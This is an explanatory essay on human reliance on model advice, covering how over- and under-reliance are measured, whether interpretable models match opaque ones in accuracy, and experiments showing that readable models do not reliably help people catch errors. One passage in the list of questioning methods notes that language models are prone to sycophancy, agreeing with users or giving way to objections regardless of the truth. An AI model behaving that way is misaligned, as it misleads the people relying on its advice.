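# Questioning opaque models: does it improve human decisions?

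## What does it mean to question a model's output, and how is decision quality measured?

Banks, courts, hospitals and employers often give their staff a model's advice and let them make the final decision. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual reason for keeping a person involved, which is to catch the model's mistakes. People have to tell those mistakes from sound recommendations, and they may do this better if they can first question the model, for example by reading its rules or asking for reasons. Whether questioning helps has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as questioning and what counts as a better decision.

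Suppose a loan officer is reviewing an application from a self-employed decorator. The bank's software gives him a risk score of 71 out of 100, which is over the bank's limit, so it recommends refusal. She has read his accounts and thinks he will repay. If the score comes from thousands of interacting terms, or if the vendor keeps the formula secret, the model is opaque (a "black box"), and she cannot trace how the application led to the score. If the score is a sum of points listed on a single page, such as points for a missed payment or a short trading history, the model is interpretable, and she can redo the sum by hand. An opaque model may also come with a post-hoc explanation, which a separate program or the model itself produces after the fact, such as "main factors: irregular income, short credit history". *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan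 and colleagues, 2018) describes simple models and post-hoc explanations as the two common ways to make a model that people can understand.

If the officer lends anyway, she overrides the model. The override is productive if the model was wrong, but she may not learn whether it was for years.

### Forms of questioning

Questioning covers anything a decision-maker does to test a model's score before acting on it. There are roughly seven ways to do this, listed here from least to most work for the decision-maker.

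1. She sees only the output. All she can do is hold the 71 against her own reading of the file.
2. She reads the model. With a points score she can find the line that cost the decorator most, and notice that the formula has no place for the two-year contract he has just signed.
3. She receives one fixed explanation. Some methods fit a simple approximation to the opaque model around this one applicant, and others estimate which past cases had most influence on his score. She gets the account that the designers chose and cannot ask for another. It may also be unfaithful: plausible to read, but wrong about what actually produced the score.
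4. She varies the inputs. She types in an extra year of trading and watches whether the score drops below the limit. Now she picks the question, and the answer is the model's actual behaviour, with no description in between.
5. She asks follow-up questions in ordinary language. For this the bank needs a language model, and language models are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user, or giving way when she objects, regardless of the truth.
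6. She hears an opposing case, in which a model argues against the recommendation.
7. She checks the output against independent evidence. She rings the client named in the contract, or asks for bank statements. Nothing in this step depends on the model.

The list is ordered by freedom, but a freer form of questioning is not necessarily a better one. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people as they worked on tasks with GPT-4, a model from 2023. The researchers had inserted false information into the model's answers. Among the people who accepted most of it, one recurring pattern was to hesitate, ask the model a follow-up question, and then adopt the wrong answer anyway.

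*Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared models in different roles and found that a devil's advocate made people less likely to follow wrong advice but more likely to reject right advice, whether the underlying model was good or poor. A model that simply recommended had the reverse effect. A model acting as an analyst, which gave implicit support instead of a direct recommendation, reduced both mistakes, but only when its performance was low.

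### Following too much, following too little

Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. The officer over-relies if she follows the score and refuses the decorator a loan he would have repaid, and under-relies if she lends to him and he defaults.

People are paired with models in the hope of complementary performance, where the two together do better than either does alone. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore compare the team with whichever of the two performs better alone. A team that outperforms the officer but not the software fails this test, and on accuracy alone the bank would have done better to use the software without her. Guo and colleagues cite many studies in which this happened, and other researchers have since pooled such studies in meta-analyses.

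Guo and colleagues also object to the usual definition of over-reliance, because it judges each decision by its outcome. Suppose the officer knows that the model is right nine times in ten on files like this one, and that she is right seven times in ten. If she follows the model and it turns out to be wrong, the usual definition counts this as over-reliance, even though she should still follow the model on the next such file. Guo and colleagues look only at cases where person and model disagree, and compare how often the person sides with the model to how often an ideal decision-maker with the same information would. They attribute part of the lost performance to siding with the model too often or too rarely overall, and the rest to siding with it on the wrong files. An officer who misjudges the model's general accuracy may only need to see its track record, while one who knows the track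 record but picks the wrong files needs a reason, or a better means, to examine each case.

The objection seems right, but most experiments still report the case-by-case rates. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 13 measured over-reliance this way, but only eight measured under-reliance. This imbalance is a bigger problem than the definition, because neither rate is very informative without the other.

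### The arithmetic of a two-option choice

Take a choice with two options, such as lend or refuse. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the model is right. Let *r* be the rate at which the person follows it when it is right, and *w* the rate at which she follows it when it is wrong. With only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation means landing on the right answer, so:

team accuracy = *a*·*r* + (1 − *a*)·(1 − *w*)

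The first term is the right advice she accepted, and the second is the wrong advice she overrode. Now suppose the model is right on 800 of 1,000 applications, so *a* = 0.8, and the bank is trying out two aids meant to help its officers use the score.

| | *r* | *w* | Right advice accepted (of 800) | Wrong advice overridden (of 200) | Team accuracy | Advice followed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
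| No aid | 0.90 | 0.60 | 720 | 80 | 0.80 | 84% |
| Aid A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 760 | 40 | 0.80 | 92% |
| Aid B | 0.95 | 0.50 | 760 | 100 | 0.86 | 86% |

Aid A does not improve accuracy, because the officers accept 40 more correct recommendations but also 40 more wrong ones. With aid B, they accept the same 40 additional correct recommendations and reject more of the wrong ones, so accuracy rises by six points. A bank that tracked only how often its staff followed the software would still pick aid A.

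At *a* = 0.8, right recommendations are four times as common as wrong ones, so a one-point rise in *r* offsets a four-point rise in *w*. This ratio depends on the model's accuracy. Aid A, which adds 0.05 to *r* and 0.20 to *w*, would raise decision accuracy by almost four points with a model that is right 95% of the time, but lower it by five points with a model that is right 60% of the time. An explanation that helped in one experiment may therefore reduce decision accuracy with a weaker model, even if people respond to it in the same way.

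The team beats the model only if the officers make more right overrides than wrong ones. Without an aid, they make 80 of each, so the team does exactly as well as the model alone. With aid B, they make 100 right overrides and 40 wrong ones. Whether that is complementary performance also depends on how well the officers do without the model, which the table doesn't show. If they would have scored 0.88 on their own, the 0.86 they reach with aid B is worse than working alone.

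Schoeffer and colleagues write the same sum as correct adherence plus correct overrides, and show that how often a person follows a model reveals little about how well she decides. In their example, a model is right on seven of ten decisions and a person follows it on seven. If she follows it on exactly the seven it gets right, she scores 100%. If one, two or all three of her overrides reject correct advice, she scores 80%, 60% or 40%. With a model of accuracy *a*, anyone who follows it in less than 2*a* − 1 of cases (60% for the bank's model) will do worse than the model, however well they choose their overrides.

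A person who cannot tell right advice from wrong follows both at the same rate. By the same algebra, if that rate rises from 70% to 90% with the bank's model, her expected accuracy rises from 0.62 to 0.74. She has become more compliant without learning to tell right advice from wrong, but a study that reported only accuracy would count whatever aid she had as a success.

### Recording the first judgement

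Neither *r* nor *w* shows whether the advice influenced a decision. If the officer had decided to refuse before she saw the score, her refusal is no evidence that she relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred when the first judgement and the advice agree. Many experimenters therefore ask for a judgement, show the advice, and then ask for a final decision. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they examined.

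The informative cases are those where the person and the model initially disagree and one of them is right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) scores these cases with two fractions. Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong answers that the person changed when the model was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers that the person kept when the model was wrong. If the officer starts out wrong on 40 files where the model is right and switches on 30, her relative AI reliance is 0.75. If she starts out right on ten files where the model is wrong and keeps her answer on four, her relative self-reliance is 0.40. With these scores, she follows most of the model's correct advice but also most of its wrong advice.

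Schoeffer and colleagues point out two limitations of this design. In many real jobs, nobody writes down an independent judgement before seeing the software's, and people who have committed to a first answer may cling to it. An experiment of this type measures what people do after they have thought for themselves, so it may make their decisions look better than they would be in those jobs.

### Weight of advice

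Some decisions are estimates and have no two options to choose between. The officer may have to put a value on the flat that the decorator offers as security. For such cases researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

Here *u*₁ is the person's estimate before she sees the model's prediction *m*, and *u*₂ is her estimate afterwards. Suppose she starts at $300,000 and the model predicts $400,000. If she ends at $350,000, she has moved half of the $100,000 gap, so the weight is 0.5 and her final estimate is an even average of her first estimate and the model's prediction. The weight is 1 if she adopts the model's prediction and 0 if she keeps her first estimate.

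Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the weight of advice in one of their apartment-price experiments. They explain that it distinguishes people who moved a long way toward the model's estimate from people who started close to it, which the final estimate alone cannot do. But the measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the model's and unstable when the two are close. Because it uses absolute values, an officer who moved away from the advice, to $250,000, would also score 0.5. Most importantly, the formula does not include the true price. If the flat later sells for $320,000, the officer who moved from $300,000 to $350,000 went halfway to the model's estimate but increased her error from $20,000 to $30,000.

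### Why trust and satisfaction are poor substitutes

In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies collected ratings such as confidence, trust or usefulness alongside behavioural measures. It is far easier to ask people how they feel about a model than to establish whether they were right. Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is how a person acts on a particular piece of advice. Schoeffer and colleagues argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. An officer who is short of time may follow a score she dislikes. Another may rate the software highly because it usually agrees with her, but that rating doesn't show that she would notice if both of them were wrong.

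People's ratings of a model don't always match how they use its output. In the first apartment-price experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in a readable two-feature model than in an opaque eight-feature one, but followed both equally closely. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger example. In that study, 180 people were given everyday problems such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two clarifying questions about their preferences. Every participant saw three answers, drawn from a pool of paragraphs that language models had written in advance, and two of the three broke a requirement stated in the brief.

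The people who had answered questions felt better understood (5.4 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9), but their reported trust did not differ significantly. They also spent less time reading, 55 seconds against 81. They accepted more answers unchanged, both correct ones (76% against 61%) and faulty ones (52% against 39%). The gap between the two acceptance rates, which is what a bank or a hospital would care about, therefore went only from 22 points to 24. Zheng and colleagues do not call the extra acceptance over-reliance, since participants could ask for changes out of taste as well as because of an error. Even so, neither the satisfaction scores nor the trust scores would have shown that more faulty answers were getting through.

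### When nobody knows the right answer

All the measures of accuracy require knowing which decisions were correct. If the officer lends to the decorator, the bank eventually finds out whether the decorator repays, but if she refuses, it never learns whether the decorator would have repaid. The decision therefore determines which outcomes anyone can see, which statisticians call the selective labels problem.

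Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, measured how a risk score changes judges' error rates in bail hearings, even though some errors can't be observed. A judge errs by releasing someone who goes on to offend, or by demanding cash from someone who would have behaved without that condition. Court records show the offences of those released, but not how the others would have behaved if released without paying. The researchers randomly chose which hearings came with a risk score. This makes the two groups of arrestees alike on average, so both contain the same share of people who would behave if released. If judges with the score release more of those people, they must be wrongly demanding cash from fewer, by the same amount. The method can therefore measure the difference in error rates between the groups, though not the error rate in either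 group. It assumes that the score affects arrestees only through the judge's decision, an assumption that could fail if, for instance, a judge told an arrestee about the score.

The researchers ran such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment, which turns nine facts about age and criminal history into risk scores and uses a fixed formula to produce a recommendation. In the interim data, decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of hearings when the judge had not seen it and in about 75% when the judge had. As with aid A, agreement rose but the error rate did not change.

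When the correct answer is never established, as with a disputed diagnosis, researchers can use an expert panel's verdict instead. Accuracy then means agreement with the panel, so a person who is right when the panel is wrong is counted as wrong.

Researchers can instead plant the errors themselves, as Liu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both did. They then know which answers are faulty, but they have also decided how many there are and how hard they are to find. In a pilot with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues tested two kinds of error. Six people spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error, so the main study used only broken requirements. Two-thirds of the answers in that study were faulty, far more than most people expect from an assistant they use daily. Overall accuracy in such an experiment is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use. The separate rates for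 right and wrong answers generalize better, though even they may change once people have learned to expect frequent errors.

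## Do opaque models predict better than interpretable ones?

If the bank replaces its opaque software with a points score that the loan officer can read, and the score is right less often, she has to make up the difference with better overrides before anyone gains. The size of that difference depends mostly on the kind of data. A good interpretable model often predicts nearly as well as the best opaque one on records in a table, such as loan files or criminal histories, but no simple model comes close on images or free text.

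The formula for team accuracy shows how much a less accurate model would affect decisions. In the earlier example, the officers without an aid overrode 40% of wrong recommendations and matched their model's 80% accuracy. If the model's accuracy falls to 79% and they treat its advice as before, their own accuracy falls to 79.5%. To get back to 80%, they would have to override about 42% of wrong recommendations, which seems achievable. If the model's accuracy fell to 70%, they would have to override 57%.

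### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case against opaque models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She calls it a myth that a model must be complex to be accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age, income or missed payments, she finds that logistic regression and short lists of rules often do about as well as deep neural networks or boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees).

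If that is right, an opaque model has drawbacks and no benefit to offset them. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the model everywhere, since one that did could replace it. An officer who knows something not in the file cannot tell how much it should change the score. Longer forms also lead to more typing errors. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of each other, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs.

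Some of Rudin's evidence comes from her own projects. When her team predicted electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms they tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her co-workers submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. She reports that the interpretable models performed as well as the explained black boxes.

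She suggests a rule that nobody may deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally good interpretable one exists. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker version looks more useful because it doesn't require anyone to settle first whether opaque models generally predict better.

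### The set of near-best models

Why would simple models do so well? Rudin does not claim that the world is simple. Her argument is that limited, noisy data leave many models almost tied for best, and some of those may be simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set of near-best models as

R(*F*, ε) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f**) + ε }

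Here *F* is the family of models under consideration, *L*(*f*) is the average loss of model *f* on the training data, and *f** is the model in *F* with the lowest loss. Researchers call this the Rashomon set, after the 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

Suppose the bank's best model misclassifies 20% of past loans, and the bank will tolerate an ε of one percentage point. The set then contains every model that misclassifies at most 21%. If the set is very large and its models differ from one another, at least one is probably simple enough to read.

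Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the argument relies on noise. Two decorators can have identical files, yet one repays and the other does not. No model that uses only the files can tell them apart. A very flexible model will partly fit such chance differences and then do worse on new applicants, which pushes analysts towards simpler models anyway.

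But a large set doesn't have to contain a simple model. A million slight variants of one neural network can all be near-best, with none of them readable. Semenova and colleagues therefore also assume that the simpler family can closely approximate the complex one. This assumption fails if, for example, irregular income is a bad sign only for applicants with a short trading history and no guarantor, and the points score has no line for that combination. It may also fail when the outcome has little noise, because then a complex model can predict much better than every simple one.

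A simple near-best model may exist but be hard to find. Finding the best small decision tree or whole-number points score can be NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The definition of "near-best" also uses training loss, so a model that is near-best on past loans may do worse on next year's. Even a small ε can matter, since an error rate one percentage point higher means 1,000 more errors on 100,000 applications.

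Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard algorithms before searching for an interpretable model. If the algorithms all score about the same, the set of near-best models may be large, and the search is more likely to succeed. This rule of thumb is useful, but similar scores don't prove that a simple, accurate model exists.

### COMPAS and reoffending

Predicting reoffending is the standard example. Dressel and Farid (2018) compared COMPAS with a classifier that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, and found the two about equally accurate.

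Rudin reports a similar result for a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

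This is good evidence that courts gain no accuracy from the secrecy of COMPAS, but weaker evidence that complexity adds no accuracy. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, people could interpret it if the company published it. A rule list that matches COMPAS may still predict less well than the best model anyone could train on the same records. For the claim that interpretable models can match the best ones, Rudin relies on other studies, in which standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well.

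### Asthma in the pneumonia records

Caruana and colleagues (2015) wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. They used an additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. *InterpretML* (2019) writes the general form as

*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ)

E[*y*] is the predicted outcome, here the probability of death, and *g* puts it on a scale where contributions can be added. β₀ is a starting value, and *f*ⱼ is the curve for feature *x*ⱼ. In a linear model every curve must be a straight line, while an additive model can let risk stay flat until age 65 and then climb, and a doctor can see that curve on a chart. *InterpretML* describes one widely used version, the explainable boosting machine, which builds its curves by training on one feature at a time, in rotation.

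In the pneumonia model, having asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of death, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there lowered their risk. The model had no information about this treatment, so asthma itself lowered the predicted risk. If a hospital had used the score to decide whom to send home, asthmatic patients could have lost the care that kept their death rate low.

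An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught this, because patients in the test data had received the same kind of care, so the false rule made the model's predictions better. An opaque model trained on the same records could easily have learned the same pattern. With the additive model, doctors could see the asthma term and correct it. That correction would probably lower the model's measured accuracy on the old records, which is a reason not to read too much into small gaps on benchmarks.

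To catch an error in an interpretable model, someone still has to inspect the model and know enough to recognize the error. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, deliberately trained an explainable boosting machine on scarce data, and it produced a curve that showed bicycle rentals rising in high winds. Anyone can see that this is odd, but seeing what is wrong with the asthma rule takes some medical knowledge.

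### Benchmarks of additive models

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned each model extensively, which took 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on such data. An interpretable model could still be less accurate on a particular dataset.

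*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes an earlier test by Johansson and colleagues on 16 bio-pharmaceutical classification tasks. The opaque models, which combined many decision trees, were more accurate, but the loss of accuracy from choosing an interpretable model was limited. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models tend to fall behind when the outcome depends on combinations of features, but remain competitive particularly on small datasets.

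The bank's choice of interpretable model also matters. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, but no opaque models. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, no method led consistently, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which would do best. A bank would have to try several interpretable models before it could conclude that they do worse on its loans.

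### Have tabular foundation models widened the gap?

Since 2025 the strongest competition has come from tabular foundation models, of which TabPFN is the best known. Developers train such a model in advance on a huge number of mostly synthetic tables. The bank would give it a table of past loans and their outcomes, add the decorator's application as a new row, and get a prediction without training anything. The bank would not get a formula for its own loans that the officer could read.

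These models have clearly pulled ahead on the public leaderboard TabArena, which Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TabArena*. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, and sets a default random forest (an average of many decision trees) at 1,000. If one model is *d* points above another, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

At launch, boosted trees were still strong contenders, and foundation models did best on small datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports late-2026 standings in which TabPFN-3 has 1,626 points and tuned linear models have about 988. Under the rating formula, TabPFN-3 should win more than 97% of its comparisons with tuned linear models.

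The developers' own reports are even more favorable. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that its strongest version scores over 200 points higher than every model outside the TabPFN family, which means it wins about three in four comparisons. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) claims that its model beats two versions of AutoGluon 1.6, a system that combines many models, on 79% to 82% of data splits.

However, an Elo rating depends on how often a model wins, not by how much. A model that beat a points score by a tenth of a percentage point on every dataset would get the same rating as one that beat it by ten percentage points. So the leaderboard shows that foundation models win much more often than linear ones, but the bank can't use it to work out how many more loans it would misjudge with a model its officers can read. Linear models also represent interpretable models poorly, since Rudin points out that additive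 models can predict far better.

Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems, and that they can't. That looks too strong in late 2026, because pretrained neural networks now regularly beat older methods on TabArena, a set of real prediction tasks. A weaker version of her claim may still hold, namely that the gain is often too small to justify an opaque model in a high-stakes decision. To test this, the bank would have to compare the error rates of both kinds of model on its own loans.

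### Images, text and open-ended questions

A points score works because each line means something on its own. A missed payment, for example, suggests higher risk in almost any loan file. In an X-ray, the information is in how thousands of pixels fit together, which an additive model with one curve per pixel cannot represent. If the patient moves slightly to the left, nearly every pixel changes while the diagnosis stays the same. Similarly, a score that counts words can sort complaints from compliments reasonably well, but it gives the same result for "the tenant sued the landlord" and "the landlord sued the tenant".

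These tasks also have less of the noise that Rudin's argument depends on. She notes that a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a better model can keep improving, whereas chance soon limits a loan model's accuracy. She accepts that complex networks dominate vision and language. Open-ended questions are also difficult for interpretable models because the output is text, and a points score that can rank applicants can't draft an answer to a question nobody anticipated.

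For images, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a new picture with stored examples, so that a bird is classified as a clay-coloured sparrow partly because its head resembles a typical sparrow's head. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were derived from. A person can see which parts matched, and those matches determine the answer. But a deep network still computes the resemblance, and nobody can work through that step by hand, so these models are only partly interpretable and hardly simple substitutes for opaque ones.

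### The cost of building one, and the data behind the comparisons

Rudin concedes that good interpretable models take more work. Someone with knowledge of the field has to decide what counts as readable, and the computation is harder. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a medical points score by hand. Better algorithms help, and CORELS solved the Broward County problem in under a minute, but Billa and colleagues found that methods designed explicitly to produce small models take significantly longer to train.

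Rudin responds that in high-stakes work an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. This is convincing for a national bail system but less so for a small hospital, and Rudin herself says that many organizations have no analysts with the right training. Tabular foundation models make the opaque option even easier, because the hospital doesn't have to train a model.

People can also read a simple model correctly and learn something false. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) simulated deaths that depended on age and body mass index, and made the relationship increasingly nonlinear. The linear model became less accurate and also a worse guide to which features mattered. The paper therefore favors boosted trees with a post-hoc explanation even where a linear model is just as accurate. This is a fair objection to linear models, but a much weaker one to additive models, which can fit curved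 relationships.

Finally, most of these comparisons use public datasets that someone has already cleaned. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept only 51. They also left out data that change over time, but a bank always uses old loans to judge new ones. Billa and colleagues deleted rows with missing values and dropped datasets with too many, but real loan files are full of gaps.

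Above all, the datasets contain only what somebody chose to put in a column. The decorator's new contract is in a letter in his file, and if the table has no column for it, a foundation model can't use it any more than a points score can. A language model could read the letter, but comparing accuracy on the table alone would miss that advantage.

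## Do people decide better with an interpretable model than with an opaque one?

Suppose the bank finds a points score that predicts defaults as accurately as its opaque software. Experiments give little support to the idea that the loan officer, who can now read the model, will notice more easily when it is wrong about the decorator. People who could read a simple model were better at guessing its output than people who saw only the output, but they did not follow its good advice more closely, and in most of the experiments they corrected its worst mistakes less. At one retailer, staff rejected an interpretable model's advice more often than an opaque one's, and their results were worse.

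### Identical predictions, different presentation

Two models usually give different advice, so if people decide better with one of them, the reason may be the advice rather than whether they could read the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the predictions the same and varying only what people saw of the model. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York City.

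The researchers split people in two ways. Half saw a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and half saw one that used eight. Within each half, some saw the model's coefficients and others saw a closed box that produced a price. The two-feature model was a short formula:

predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For a flat with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives $1,015,000. The eight-feature model kept these three numbers and added terms for things like the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The researchers picked flats for which both models gave the same price after rounding to the nearest $100,000. Everyone saw all eight facts about each flat, whichever model they had.

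In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and learned what each had sold for. They then estimated the prices of twelve new flats without feedback. For each new flat, four groups guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. A fifth group made its estimates without a model. The first ten of the twelve flats were ordinary, and the average results for those ten were as follows.

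| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own estimate and the model's | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Interpretable, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Opaque, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Opaque, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
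| No model | | | $331,000 |

People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing the model's prediction, as the researchers had expected. People who saw eight coefficients guessed worst, even compared with those who saw none. A model can therefore be fully visible and still be too much for a person to work through.

The researchers had also expected people to follow the two-feature formula more closely than the opaque eight-feature model on ordinary flats, where following it would have improved their estimates, but they found no significant difference. Understanding the formula didn't make people's own estimates more accurate either. The largest gap between any two groups given a model was about $16,000, roughly 1% of the average price.

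All four groups did far better than people without a model, but none did as well as the model alone, so none of the four versions produced complementary performance. The two-feature formula missed the true price by about $178,000 on average, before rounding, based on the errors that the paper lists for each flat. People moved away from its estimates, which added about $55,000 to the average error.

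A second experiment recruited 750 new participants and cut the prices to a tenth to match typical American ones. The results were much the same, except that people no longer reported significantly more confidence in the two-feature formula than in the opaque eight-feature model.

### The flat with three bathrooms

The last two flats were there to see whether people would catch a large mistake. The researchers had noticed that the models put a very high value on bathrooms, so they made up a flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. The formula gives

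3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The model would predict $816,000 for the same flat with one bathroom, so two extra bathrooms in a home for one or two people account for nearly half of the predicted price. The flat is made up, so it has no true price, but the researchers were confident that $1.5 million was far too high.

Anyone who saw the coefficients could have found the reason, because the screen showed the $350,000 per bathroom. The researchers had guessed that these people would correct the price more. Instead, they stayed closer to the model's prediction than people with an opaque model did. The effect was small in the first experiment, about a fifth of a standard deviation when converted from the test statistic, and about a third in the second.

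The other unusual flat was a real one, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature formula predicted $1.19 million. People without a model came closest to the true price, those with an opaque model did worse, and those with an interpretable model did worst, although every group came closer than the model itself. The model helped everyone on ordinary flats, but on this one it made people's estimates less accurate, especially when they could see how it worked.

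### Why did seeing the formula make errors harder to catch?

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve flats by themselves, then revised their estimates after being shown the model. This time people with an interpretable model corrected the two overpriced flats about as much as people with an opaque one. The average weight of advice, which measures how much people relied on the model, was also similar, at 0.64 for the two-feature formula and 0.60 for the opaque eight-feature model. The difference was not significant. When the researchers labelled the same opaque predictions as the work of a "human expert", the weight was 0.61.

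Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why the gap disappeared. One was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the earlier experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Someone who knew the formula would guess a price near $1.5 million for the three-bathroom flat. People with an opaque model wrongly assumed it would take the odd layout into account, so they guessed lower, which may have lowered their own estimates too. In the third experiment, everyone saw their own first estimate instead.

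The other idea was information overload. Coefficients, multiplications and a running total may distract people from the flat itself, so that they never notice it has three bathrooms and one bedroom. Someone who has first priced the flat on their own has already looked at it properly.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, was designed to test this explanation. The researchers dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. For half the participants they also added a message that marked the unusual flats as possible outliers. For the flat with three bathrooms, the average estimates were:

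| | Interpretable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| No message | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| Message | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |

Without the message, people again corrected the price less if they saw the formula. They had no guess on the screen this time, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. The difference disappeared with the message. The researchers found the same pattern with an even stranger flat, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

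The result fits the overload account but does not prove it, because the researchers recorded estimates and did not observe where people looked or what they were thinking. If overload were the cause, people should also have missed the mistake on unusual flats more often with eight visible coefficients than with two, but the number of features had no strong effect on whether they caught it. People may instead treat the visible sum as a justification. A price of $1.5 million looks less arbitrary when it comes with three lines of arithmetic, and a warning that the flat is unusual gives people a reason to doubt the sum. The two explanations call for different remedies, since a less crowded screen would help with overload but would not make the formula less persuasive.

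In either case the message had a larger effect than the formula. It lowered the average estimate by about $160,000 for people who could read the model and by about $50,000 for people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that designers could train a second model to detect unusual cases and alert people to them. But the messages in the experiment appeared on flats the researchers had chosen because the model got them wrong. A real detector would also flag unusual cases that the model had priced well, and some people would then wrongly adjust those prices too.

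People's first estimates may not be independent of a model they have already used. In a small preliminary experiment, people priced a flat, saw the model and its prediction, revised their estimate and went on to the next flat. Those with the two-feature formula soon gave first estimates that were closer to the model's, before seeing its prediction. The researchers suspect that these people had learned the coefficients, so in the main experiment they collected all twelve initial estimates before showing anyone the model. An officer who has worked with a points score for a year has probably learned it too, so her first judgement of the decorator may already reflect much of the score.

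### Allocating stock at a fashion company

The people who priced flats were not professionals, and they earned a fixed fee regardless of how well they did. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment with employees whose job was to decide how many of each product a fashion company should send to each of its stores. *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* (Brown) identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman.

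For half of the decisions, the employees received a recommendation from an interpretable model, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendation came from a machine learning model that was much harder to follow. It used sixteen weeks of sales and other information, such as promotions and holidays. Both models' recommendations conflicted with the employees' initial judgments.

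The employees accepted recommendations more often and performed better with the opaque model than with an interpretable model of similar accuracy. When they overruled the interpretable model, stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less revenue. Brown gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to say how much money a company would lose by choosing the interpretable model.

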